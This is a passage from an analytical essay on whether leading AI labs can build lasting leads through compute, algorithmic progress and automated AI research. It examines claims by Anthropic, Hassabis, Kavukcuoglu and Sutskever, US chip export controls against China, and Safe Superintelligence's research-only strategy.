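In its May paper, Anthropic wrote that most gains in AI capability had historically come from using more compute. Less than seven months later, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of gains in recent years. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thought that a lab might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in any single training run. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish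 made a similar point the same day, which 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) summarised as AI getting stronger without piling up chips.

Both statements could be true, since the May paper covers more than a decade and Kaplan only the last few years. Each also suited the policy Anthropic was arguing for at the time. In May, it wanted tighter chip controls. In December, Kaplan was arguing that regulators should not judge a model by its training compute. Laws in California and New York do so, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

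The December figure makes China's shortage look less serious in one respect. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If Horinger's chips ran at 40% of their peak, they could complete 10^26 operations in about five weeks, or in three to twelve weeks across Cottier and Bye's range. A Chinese lab with Anthropic's methods could therefore train a comparable model on a site that already exists. It would have to make tens of thousands of Huawei chips work together, which is hard. But the Chinese delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

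Amodei's premise that the most powerful AI will need millions of chips now looks doubtful for the training run. It may still hold for the research before training and for running millions of copies afterwards.

Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. His statement about better methods weakens the claim that more chips lead directly to better models by letting a lab train bigger ones. It leaves open the claim that more chips help a lab find better methods by letting it run more experiments, and Anthropic's argument relies mainly on this second claim. Kaplan's statement supports that claim only if Anthropic found its better methods because it had so many chips. Testing this would require comparing Anthropic with a lab that had equally good researchers and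 far fewer chips, and Kaplan made no such comparison.

Some evidence supports the route through experiments. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) discusses methods that barely help small models but help large ones a lot. In his hypothetical example, a method improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. A lab that can run only small tests might discard the method.

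Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, give a reason for caution about this argument. They trained small models on selected pairings of public training methods from one year and public training text from the same or another year, covering 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model recipes made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Anthropic says that China has plenty of data. However, labs also need compute to filter and generate data. Patel and Han's largest models also used only one ten-millionth of the compute of a run of 10^26 operations, so the result may not hold at the frontier.

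#### Does scarcity lead to better methods?

Some observers think export controls backfire, because labs with few chips have to find more efficient methods. Their main example in 2025 was DeepSeek, which had improved how a model stores its working memory of a text. It had also further developed mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text.

Amodei replied that the controls were not the main reason for these innovations. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Hopper-generation Nvidia chips, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the big American labs had. If that is right, DeepSeek is poor evidence that a shortage of chips spurs innovation, and it can't support Anthropic's view that a lab short of chips would fall behind.

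By 2026 the shortage was more severe. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) described Chinese executives as cautious about catching up, and Anthropic cites others who named compute as their main constraint. They are well placed to know, but they may also have a reason to complain if they hope Washington will relax the controls or Beijing will give them money.

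Amodei's better reply was that a lab that finds a cheaper method spends the savings on a smarter model. This reply holds even if scarcity does make researchers more inventive. If DeepSeek publishes a method that halves the cost of training, an American lab with ten times as many chips will use it too, and can still train with ten times as much effective compute as DeepSeek. Scarcity helps China catch up only if Chinese labs keep their methods secret, or if the methods suit weak hardware much better than strong hardware.

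Cheap models could still help China in other ways. Anthropic concedes that China might gain more from slightly worse AI than the United States does from the best, if China adopted that AI faster at home and sold it more widely abroad.

### Whether better methods lead to a lasting lead

American labs have had more compute than Chinese ones for years, but something has kept that advantage from producing a large lead. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months", and a year earlier RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would draw level by the end of 2025 despite America's advantage in chips.

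The growth equation for fully automated research shows how wide the gap would be if no American methods leaked to Chinese labs. With an elevenfold compute advantage, Davidson and Houlden's middle value of 0.6 for λ, and an r of exactly 1, American methods would improve 4.2 times as fast as Chinese ones. If American efficiency rose sixfold a year, Chinese efficiency would rise about 1.5-fold. After one year, Chinese labs working alone would need more than three further years to reach the level American labs had already reached. Present-day research is only partly automated and the compute gap may be smaller, but the current lead of several months still suggests that a great deal leaks.

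Anthropic says Chinese labs keep up through smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation, and by using American models as tools for their own research. Governments and labs can do something about all of these, but much less about published papers, staff who change jobs, or the knowledge that a rival has made an approach work. If most of the leakage comes from these last three, closing the loopholes will widen the lead by less than Anthropic hopes.

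If every method leaked at once, Chinese labs could make up for the compute gap and match an American model as soon as better methods had cut the compute it needed by a factor of 11. How long this takes depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least compute. It found that the compute needed fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, a much faster fall than other estimates give.

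| Source of the estimate | Fall in compute cost per year | Lag from an 11-fold compute gap |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's guess in January 2025 | 4× | 21 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 16 months |
| MIRI, low | 16× | 10 months |
| MIRI, high | 60× | 7 months |

The slower estimates put the lag within Anthropic's range of 12–24 months, and the faster ones put it below 12 months. So a lead as long as Anthropic wants is plausible even without self-reinforcement. But it would grow only if the compute gap also grew, and faster algorithmic progress would shorten it.

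The calculation assumes that each country puts the same share of its chips into its largest training run, which may not be true. National totals can also be misleading. If China pooled its chips in one lab while America divided its own equally among four, the Chinese lab would have more than a third as much compute as each American lab. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that the tighter controls could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, which is less than Anthropic's figure of 12 months.

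In the remaining step of the argument, AI helps build its successors. This widens America's lead only if Chinese research speeds up less than American research. Chinese labs have good models of their own, so a lag of a few months in model quality may not matter much at first.

The number of chips probably matters more. Automated researchers run on chips, so a country with 11 times the compute can run 11 times as many automated researchers, even if both countries have the same model. China would be short of both AI labour and compute for experiments, so whether AI labour can replace experiments matters less than it does between labs with equal compute. Anthropic's argument is stronger for countries than for companies, because American labs can all buy chips from the same suppliers, while China can't if the export controls work.

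### Whether the argument feeds a race

Anthropic thinks a large American lead would make AI safer, because if Chinese labs are close behind, American companies feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate. It also expects China to be more willing to cooperate on safety when America is far ahead. In his September essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down would allow an extra year or two for safety research without giving up America's lead. In November, he called for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents.

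China can read the argument too, and a follower that fears falling behind for good has the most reason to race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Anthropic's paper discusses how China might catch up through loopholes, but hardly considers that it might respond with sabotage or a crash programme.

The Chinese response so far has been hostile, at least in public. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took the September essay as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a policy observer, said Amodei contradicts himself by wanting China's cooperation in pacing AI while trying to restrict its chips. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding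 national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". Beijing has more reason to steal from Anthropic if it sees the company that way.

DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote in a blog post, translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), that slowing his own work would achieve nothing because other companies would carry on, so he had to join the "cruel arms race". He added that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. One researcher's view is weak evidence about Chinese policy, but his reasoning is almost the same as Anthropic's reason for not pausing alone, and it leads both to keep building.

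Even with a two-year lead over China, the American labs would still be racing one another. They compete for the same customers and researchers, and they are only months apart. The lead would give them time to be cautious only if they agreed to use it that way, which is why Amodei's September plan included common limits among companies in democratic countries.

Critics in the United States disagree with Amodei for opposite reasons. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objected that his 2025 essay offered a choice between a world dominated by American AI and one dominated by Chinese AI. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused him of agitating for an AI cold war. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought he was helping China.

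In a footnote to the 2025 essay, Amodei answered the charge of seeking domination by writing that he wanted to prevent authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, not to deny them the benefits of AI in science and medicine. Export controls are a crude way to do this, because the same chips can run military and medical systems. China could still use less advanced chips or buy medical services from abroad, but it would then depend on a rival for them.

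Bauschard also questions how a small advantage in models would become military power, since factories, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. Anthropic's best answer is the example of hacking. Its Mythos Preview model can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks, and with its help Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone repaired the flaws. The example is strong evidence that a few months can matter, but weaker evidence for a *lasting* advantage, because an attacker's lead is less useful once defenders have fixed their software.

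Anthropic also has money at stake. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that it competes with Chinese open models, which customers can download and run themselves. Karpf noted that the company was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion ahead of its share sale. All three policies in the May paper would help its business. Tighter chip controls would weaken its Chinese competitors, action against distillation would protect its models, and government promotion of American AI abroad would bring it customers.

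This doesn't make the argument wrong. The Council on Foreign Relations, which sells no AI models, also wants to keep the export controls. Outsiders can check the chip figures against sales records and satellite images, but they can't easily check how much Chinese labs have gained from distillation, because the evidence is in the American companies' own account logs. Anthropic relies heavily on that evidence to explain why China has stayed so close.

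## What Google DeepMind's leaders have said

Demis Hassabis has been less certain than Amodei that automated research will let anyone pull far ahead. In June 2025, when he still ran Google DeepMind, he said a small lead could become enormous or could hardly matter. He has since said that a gap is growing between a few leading labs, as a group, and everyone else.

### A lead of ten minutes, or a few days

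Hassabis gave his fullest answer in a filmed interview, WIRED's *Demis Hassabis On The Future of Work in the Age of AI* (2025). The journalist Steven Levy asked him about a view he attributed to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In Levy's account, Schmidt said that if China, for example, reached AGI even ten minutes before a rival, its lead would keep growing and the rival could never catch up. This is a very strong claim of a permanent lead, but Levy was paraphrasing from memory. Schmidt may have meant the ten minutes figuratively, or attached conditions that Levy left out.

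Levy assumed that Hassabis didn't believe a lead would reinforce itself, but Hassabis replied that it was "an unknown". In what he called the hard takeoff scenario, AGI systems improve themselves extremely fast, perhaps by coding their own successors. A slight lead of, say, a few days "could suddenly become a chasm if that was true". But self-improvement might not accelerate like that, he said, and then if two labs reached AGI at around the same time, it would make little difference which was first.

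The "few days" in this answer refers to the size of the initial lead. Hassabis did not say how long that lead would take to become a chasm.

A lead of a few days would matter that much only if progress were extraordinarily fast. At today's estimated sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, a three-day lead gives an efficiency advantage of about 1.5%. If efficiency doubled every 11 days, as Davidson and Houlden's middle values imply for the period just after full automation, the advantage would be 21%. On the same values, software would have to become more than a hundred billion times as efficient before a three-day lead gave a twofold advantage. If returns to research were better than those values assume, a much smaller gain would be enough. So the chasm requires very strong acceleration as well as automated research, and Hassabis did make it conditional on such acceleration.

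His other case, in which timing hardly matters, is sound for labs that are otherwise equal. But a lab with twice as many chips as its rival could still pull ahead after both reached AGI at the same time.

Levy had earlier asked Hassabis whether the world would change all at once when AGI arrived. Hassabis expected "more of an incremental shift", because factories, robots and other physical things change slowly. He said the full effects might take another decade or more. He was not responding to Schmidt's claim, and he did not address whether one lab would pull away from another.

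Levy then asked whether Hassabis felt he had better be first, in case Schmidt was right. Hassabis didn't answer directly. He talked about the pressures on the field and the danger that someone might build the first AI systems unsafely or with the wrong values. A lab leader could want to be first for that reason without believing that an early lead compounds, because the first systems might have a lasting influence even if their builder's lead never grows.

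### Davos: can the loop close?

In January 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, interviewed Hassabis and Amodei together in Davos. She asked how likely models were to "close the loop", meaning to improve themselves without people. She called this the crux of the winner-takes-all view, and asked whether AI might instead be a normal technology in which followers can catch up.

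Hassabis said AI would definitely not be a normal technology. But in the World Economic Forum transcript, he called whether the loop can fully close "an unknown". He could see it working in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In the natural sciences, somebody may have to make a compound or run an experiment to find out whether the AI was right. He also counted robotics as part of AGI, and physical hardware could limit how fast a system improves itself. He thought AI still lacked the creativity to come up with a new question or theory, rather than solve a problem people had already posed.

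These limits apply to every lab, so they affect how fast AI progresses but give little indication of which lab will win. Hassabis did not answer the part of the question about followers. Minton Beddoes had also combined two issues that are better kept separate, because if the loop closes at several labs within a few months of each other, none of them necessarily takes everything.

Amodei and Hassabis differed about the order of events. Amodei expected AI that is good at coding and AI research to speed up the development of AI at the level of a Nobel laureate. Hassabis said that in some domains, "you may need AGI itself" before the self-improvement loop can close, according to the cleaner transcript in Gee (2026), *Letters #314/315*. A front-runner's advantage could compound for a year or two before anyone has AGI if Amodei is right. If Hassabis is right, how fast people work will still limit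 progress for most of that period, and several labs may still be close together when they reach AGI.

Amodei said that if America stopped selling chips to China, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out". He did not seem to expect to win everything or lose everything.

They agreed that the most important thing to watch over the next year was AI systems building AI systems. Hassabis added that if self-improvement didn't "deliver the goods on its own", the field would need other advances. He named world models, which simulate how an environment behaves, and continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its training ends. He therefore treats continual learning as separate from self-improvement, although Axios presented another of his Davos remarks about continual learning as an example of recursive self-improvement.

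### Three or four labs pull away

Hassabis made his strongest claim about a growing lead in April 2026, on *20VC*, a podcast by the investor Harry Stebbings. Stebbings asked whether AI models would become interchangeable or whether one or two labs would keep accelerating ahead of the others. Hassabis chose neither. In the transcript published by Versolexis, he says of the three or four leading labs, including his own, that "the gap is starting to pull away", because coding and maths tools help to build the next generation of models. (A second transcript, *Demis Hassabis*, has a "maybe" before "the three or four leading labs", which makes the claim slightly softer.)

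The claim is that the group's lead is already growing, partly because AI helps with research, and not that Google DeepMind or any other member is pulling ahead of the rest of the group.

Hassabis's explanation is incomplete, though. Better tools widen the gap only if outsiders get less help from them, and anyone can pay to use Codex or Claude Code. The leading labs would still have an edge if their researchers used stronger, unreleased models or could afford to run many more copies, but he mentioned neither possibility.

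His remarks about compute in the same interview explain the gap better. He called it the biggest bottleneck, partly because researchers need it for experiments. He said a new idea has to work at a reasonable scale, or it may fail when a lab puts it into its main system. A start-up with excellent coding tools but few chips therefore can't find out which of its ideas would work in a large model, and automated researchers would only give it more ideas to test.

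Hassabis gave a second reason for the gap, which has little to do with automation. He said labs were finding it harder to get the same gains from the same ideas, so those able to invent new algorithms would have "a bigger advantage over the next few years".

When old ideas run out, followers should benefit, because the leader exhausts them first and slows down. The leader benefits only if it also finds the next idea. Three months earlier, Hassabis had said that AI couldn't yet come up with new theories, so for now the search presumably depends mostly on human researchers. A lab with the best researchers may stay ahead for a long time, but its lead would not be self-reinforcing in the sense discussed here, because its AI would not have produced the next advance.

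The second reason also reflects well on Google. Hassabis credited its laboratories with about 90% of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry and said he would bet on them to make any that were still missing. He put the chance that some were missing at about 50%. If that estimate is right, luck will matter too, and a lab outside the group could make the discovery if it had the chips to test it.

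Hassabis also said in the interview that the open-source community usually needs about six months to work out and re-implement the leading labs' ideas, which makes the growing gap seem less certain. A fixed delay limits the lead in time, so he may have meant that the gap would grow only in capability, or he may have expected the delay to get longer.

Stebbings also asked how DeepMind had caught up with its competitors over the previous two or three years. Hassabis credited a reorganisation in which Google brought its researchers together and pooled its compute to build one large model, instead of the two or three versions it had been building. By his account, then, a follower closed the gap by managing its researchers and compute better, though few followers have as much of either as Google does.

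He has described the gap with China differently. TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, an undated summary of another interview, reports that he put America's lead at "months, not years" and thought it was narrowing. He thought Chinese labs were very good at following but had not shown that they could invent algorithms beyond the frontier. The interview is probably older than the one with Stebbings, because Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years, whereas in April he saw a very good chance of it within five. He may have changed his mind about China in between, but if he hasn't, he does not think the three or four labs are pulling away from everyone.

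### Soft self-improvement, and the foothills

When Axios asked Hassabis about recursive self-improvement in May 2026 (*DeepMind CEO*), he said that "all the leading labs are quite focused on that", and that it would bring clear gains in research speed as well as risks. He described what already existed as "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents were making engineers much more productive.

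Hassabis's claim is about a speed-up in the field in general. It resembles Altman's "larval version" of recursive self-improvement from a year earlier, since in both cases people still run the research. Amodei's "soft takeoff" is a different idea, which describes how smoothly progress accelerates. Either soft self-improvement or a fully automated loop could in principle produce smooth growth or sudden jumps.

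Hassabis got more attention that month for saying at Google's developer conference that people would one day look back and realise they had been standing in the "foothills of the singularity". In January he had dismissed Elon Musk's talk of the singularity as "very premature", according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg interview.

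Hassabis had changed his mind less than this suggests. In a talk at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) published in June, he said he used "singularity" to mean the new era that will surround the arrival of AGI, which he expected in 2030, give or take a year. Many people use the word for the point at which AI improves itself faster than humans can understand or control. He used "foothills" to mean that a lot of work remained. He also told Axios that he had picked "a little bit provocative" terms to get governments and economists to prepare. The phrase is good evidence that he thinks AGI is near, but it isn't a claim about self-improvement or about anyone's lead.

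At Stanford, Hassabis also described two races, one between countries and one between companies. He said the race was "pretty life or death" for the companies, and he thought they were in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by defecting although all would be better off cooperating. A lab that takes longer to make a model safe loses ground to one that just releases it. This is close to Favaro and Clark's argument against pausing alone, but Hassabis said only that the defector gets "some advantage". That would be true even if the advantage disappeared a few months later, so the race he describes doesn't require self-reinforcing leads.

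He would have preferred a single research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if that had delayed AGI by perhaps ten years. He also complained that some of his peers were "way too certain" in their claims, and suspected that the need to raise money influenced some of what people in the industry say. Google can fund its research from the profits of its other businesses, so he has less need to impress investors than Altman or Amodei, though Google's shareholders also expect him to justify the spending.

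### Kavukcuoglu's account of Google's recovery

*Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the lab in August 2026, after model delays and several prominent departures. That month, the research firm SemiAnalysis declared Gemini finished and wrote that DeepMind was no longer a leading lab. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, and by November it was back at the top of AI rankings.

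Kavukcuoglu explained the recovery in a Financial Times interview, which appeared in Arabic as Al Bayan's *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (2026). He attributed the leap in capability and faster releases to self-improvement, which the Arabic text defines as a technique that lets AI systems develop themselves. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor, but the article describes it as AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

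The weaker description is probably more accurate. It matches what Hassabis called soft self-improvement in May, and The News International reports that about 88% of the lab's code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. In October, Google DeepMind reported that it had found no significant speed-up in its progress, which is hard to reconcile with even a modest version of the claim. Kavukcuoglu may have had later models in mind, or he may have been speaking loosely.

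Kavukcuoglu also gave a more ordinary explanation, which was that Google had worked out where it needed to invest six or seven months earlier, and those investments had gradually succeeded one after another. The decisions would date from around April or May, when Hassabis was still in charge. AI tools may have helped Google carry them out faster, but Kavukcuoglu did not say how much of the gain came from the tools and how much from the choice of investments.

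He had reason to present the results favorably. Al Bayan reports that Alphabet had lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day in October, when investors balked at its plan to spend $205 billion on AI during the year. That spending is easier to justify if the laboratory's AI speeds up its own development than if the laboratory only guessed right in the spring.

Google's recovery is also relevant to what Hassabis said in April about the leading group. If the gap between that group and everyone else were compounding quickly, a lab that dropped out in August should have struggled to get back by November. But SemiAnalysis may have been wrong to write Google off. Google also designs its own AI chips and builds its own data centres, so its return is weak evidence that a company without those could do the same.

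Jeff Dean, Noam Shazeer and Oriol Vinyals, who appeared with Kavukcuoglu in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, left Google after the summer's reorganisation. If the ability to invent new algorithms separates labs, as Hassabis argued, their departures ought to hurt Google. Kavukcuoglu said that such moves were common in AI and had not affected Google's work, and that developing star researchers was one of its great strengths. The models released that autumn can't show whether the departures hurt Google, because it had decided on much of the work behind them before the three left.

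Kavukcuoglu was much less guarded than Hassabis about who would come out ahead. He said Google's fixed goal was to reach AGI first, and he was completely certain that Google would set the standard for the frontier. He based this on its research team and its ability to pay for AI and make money from it. He also called its control of everything from chips to finished products a particular strength. He said that although Google's teams compete for scarce chips and budgets, their work adds up and each part helps the others. This is a kind of compounding advantage, but Google would have it even if AI did none of the research.

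## Safe Superintelligence's choice to do research without products

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell their models and put part of the income into building better ones. Safe Superintelligence sells nothing, and Sutskever's strategy depends on it catching up anyway. If the leading labs' products and research tools do widen their lead, a company with neither should have little chance of doing so.

### From the founding statement to the Nvidia deal

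Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he helped lead the failed attempt to remove Altman. According to Hetzner (2024), he founded the new company with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple.

In its founding statement, Safe Superintelligence called itself a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". This meant building superintelligence without selling weaker systems along the way. The founders wanted to shield safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressure. They still wanted to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

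Investors backed this plan with $1 billion in September 2024, at a valuation that Fortune (2025) put at $5 billion. In 2025 the company raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's first two years.

Meta tried to buy the company during the 2025 fundraising. Sutskever refused, but Gross, then chief executive, left in June and joined Meta. In a message to staff and investors, posted in Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025), Sutskever announced that he was taking over and wrote, "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do."

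On July 27, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in Safe Superintelligence and would give it access to Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's newest generation of computing systems. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, quotes Safe Superintelligence's explanation for wanting more compute, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." The company expected to have ten times as much within 12 months.

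Neither company disclosed the size of the investment or how much compute Safe Superintelligence already had, so outsiders can't tell how much compute a tenfold increase would give it. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put Nvidia's investment at about $5 billion and the total raised at $7 billion, without giving a source. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the company had already raised $3 billion by November 2025, which would bring the total to about $8 billion. For comparison, Nvidia has agreed to supply another young company, Thinking Machines Lab, with at least a gigawatt of the same systems.

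In August, the investor Gavin Baker said that Safe Superintelligence would release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had access to a new model that would be the year's most important release, but did not name it. Both men's firms own part of Safe Superintelligence, so they have a financial reason to sound enthusiastic. As of early December, the company does not appear to have released a model. Globes reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, the kind of pressure he founded the company to avoid.

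### Why Sutskever thinks the age of scaling is over

Sutskever explained his reasoning to Patel in November 2025, in the interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research, in which people tried many ideas, and the years from about 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Labs had found that a network reliably got better if they made it larger and trained it on more text with more compute. Companies liked this approach because it carried little risk, whereas researchers looking for a new idea may not find one.

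He said that age was ending because the supply of text is finite and because labs had already scaled so far that he doubted another hundredfold increase would transform everything. "So it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers," he said.

Sutskever's main complaint about current models is that they generalise "dramatically worse than people". He described a model that fixes a bug by introducing another, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He also compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, but he said models resemble the first. A teenager, by contrast, can learn to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever had ideas about what models lack but would not describe them.

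Sutskever predicted that existing methods would "go some distance and then peter out". He thought models could keep improving and their makers could still earn "stupendous" revenue, but that these methods would not produce a system that learns as well as a person. He expected such a system in 5 to 20 years.

Ten months later, existing methods had not stalled. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported that Brockman called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap". Brockman was promoting a product, but in the same month Amodei called for a slower pace because progress had been so fast. Sutskever's forecast may still come true, since he gave no date for the stall.

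Kaplan's statement that better methods had driven most recent gains partly supports Sutskever, because it implies that ideas mattered more than scale. However, Anthropic found many of those methods while also selling products, so an age of research doesn't necessarily favour a company that does only research.

### Why less compute might be enough

Sutskever argued that important ideas have often needed little compute. In 2012, researchers used two graphics chips to build AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom. The 2017 experiments behind the transformer, the design most language models use, each took no more than 64 chips, which he guessed equaled about two modern ones. He accepted that more compute helps a lab build the best possible system, especially when everyone uses the same approach.

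He then compared Safe Superintelligence's budget with those of its rivals. The company had raised $3 billion, far less than they had, but the rivals spend much of their money on running models for customers. They also need sales staff and engineers, and some of their researchers work on product features. After these costs, he said, the difference in what is left for research becomes "a lot smaller".

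Patel objected that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that large labs split their research compute among many projects and types of model.

His answer is reasonable for a single line of research. If Safe Superintelligence spread its $3 billion over three years, it would have $1 billion a year for everything. OpenAI could divide its experiment budget equally among five or six projects and give each $1 billion a year. But OpenAI can also move compute between projects when a result looks promising, and Safe Superintelligence has no such reserve.

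### Gradual release, even on a straight shot

When Patel asked whether the company still planned a straight shot, Sutskever said "Maybe". He still saw an advantage in avoiding what he called the rat race, which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he might change the plan, either because superintelligence could take a long time to build or because he saw value in having the most powerful AI out in the world.

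He also said that even a straight shot would include gradual release: "Gradualism would be an inherent component of any plan." Plans would differ only in what the company releases first. This is partly because he imagines superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job quickly. It would join an organisation like a new employee and learn by trial and error, so its makers could not deliver it as a finished product.

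Over the previous year, Sutskever had come to see more value in releasing AI early. He said that people find it hard to imagine AI much more powerful than what they use, and he thought this was true even of most people who work on AI. Seeing the AI therefore persuades them more than reading an essay about it. He expected that once AI felt powerful, companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety and fierce competitors would begin to work together on it. The limits that Altman and Amodei proposed in autumn 2026 are a step in that direction, although their companies have not agreed on any yet. Sutskever also wanted some cap on the power of the strongest superintelligence, but he did not know how to impose one.

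### What he has said about AI that does AI research

Patel described two ways such a learner might improve very fast. It could become as good as the best people at AI research and then improve its own learning algorithm. Or a company could deploy copies in every kind of job and pool what they learned, so that one model could do all the work in the economy without recursive self-improvement. Patel asked Sutskever whether he expected an intelligence explosion from this broad deployment.

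Sutskever said very rapid economic growth was possible, but its speed was hard to predict because "the world is just really big" and different parts of it move at different speeds. He expected faster growth in countries with friendlier rules. He did not say whether a system that was good at AI research would rapidly improve itself.

Elsewhere in the interview, he called self-improving AI the "one big idea that everyone has been locked into" and said this was because there are more companies than ideas. He thought it would be better to build an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". He objected to making self-improvement the goal but did not predict that it would fail.

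He was more sceptical about its speed. Patel noted that many people expect "a million Ilyas in a server" to produce superintelligence very quickly. Sutskever said there would definitely be diminishing returns, because research needs people who think differently from one another. In the growth equation for AI research, this implies a low λ, the exponent that accounts for duplicated effort. A million copies make progress about 4,000 times as fast as one copy if λ is 0.6, but only about 63 times as fast if it is 0.3. Sutskever also thought models from different companies resemble one another because they learn from much the same data, so mixing them may not add much variety.

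### Whether the first to arrive keeps the lead

The straight-shot plan gives up years of revenue to build superintelligence directly, which can look like a bet that the first lab to succeed will win everything. Patel put this view to Sutskever, suggesting that the first company with a continually learning model would keep the gains by default.

Sutskever disagreed. He thought several such AIs would most likely appear "roughly at the same time". If one company did get there first, its rivals would not immediately know how, but they would know that something different was possible, and "that is information". He said that in the past, when one company made an advance, others scrambled to produce something similar, and competition pushed prices down. He expected the same again, with companies specialising. One might become very good at litigation, for example, after putting a great deal of compute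 and experience into it, and others would not want to repeat that learning.

Patel replied that the first company could put a copy of its learner into every job. Sutskever called this "a valid argument" but said he had a strong intuition that this would not happen. He gave no further reason. A shortage of chips could be one, but only if the first company had too few to train its AI for every job at once and so left some jobs to its rivals.

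In this interview, Patel suggested that a lead could be permanent, and Sutskever argued against it. The founding statement, the 2025 message to staff and the announcement with Nvidia also contain no claim that the first company to reach superintelligence will stay ahead. Sutskever may have made a stronger claim to investors in private, but the $32 billion valuation is weak evidence of that, because investors could also profit if the company shared the market with others or was sold to a buyer such as Meta.

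The plan also makes sense without a lasting lead. Sutskever told Patel that things could go well for quite some time if the "first N" of these very powerful systems cared about sentient life. A lab with that aim has reason to try to be among the first, even if it expects others to catch up. He described the company as "an attempt to be a voice and a participant".

### What must be true for the bet to succeed

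For a lab without products to arrive first, at least three things have to be true:

1. A new idea matters more than having the most compute.
2. The lab can keep the idea secret for long enough.
3. Rivals' automated research does not find the idea sooner.

#### An idea that matters more than compute

AlexNet and the transformer show that a few chips can be enough to *find* an important idea. Patel pointed out that the transformer became the standard only after researchers tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. A lab with 50 promising ideas therefore has to find out which of them will still work in a large model, which is the problem Hassabis described.

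A company with $3 billion could probably pay for several large training runs, but it would find it harder to match the thousands of experiments that a larger lab uses to decide what to put into a run. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That many operations would take about 70 million hours on an H100 chip running at 40% of its peak, which would cost roughly $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

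The deal with Nvidia fits Sutskever's account, because he always expected to scale up an idea after proving it. But it also means the company now depends on computing power, which its rivals have more of. If scaling up its idea takes a year, the company has to keep the idea secret for that year.

#### A secret that lasts

Safe Superintelligence guards its work closely. 机器之心 reported that the company had published no research in two years. Because it has no product on sale, rivals have also had no outputs from its models to distill.

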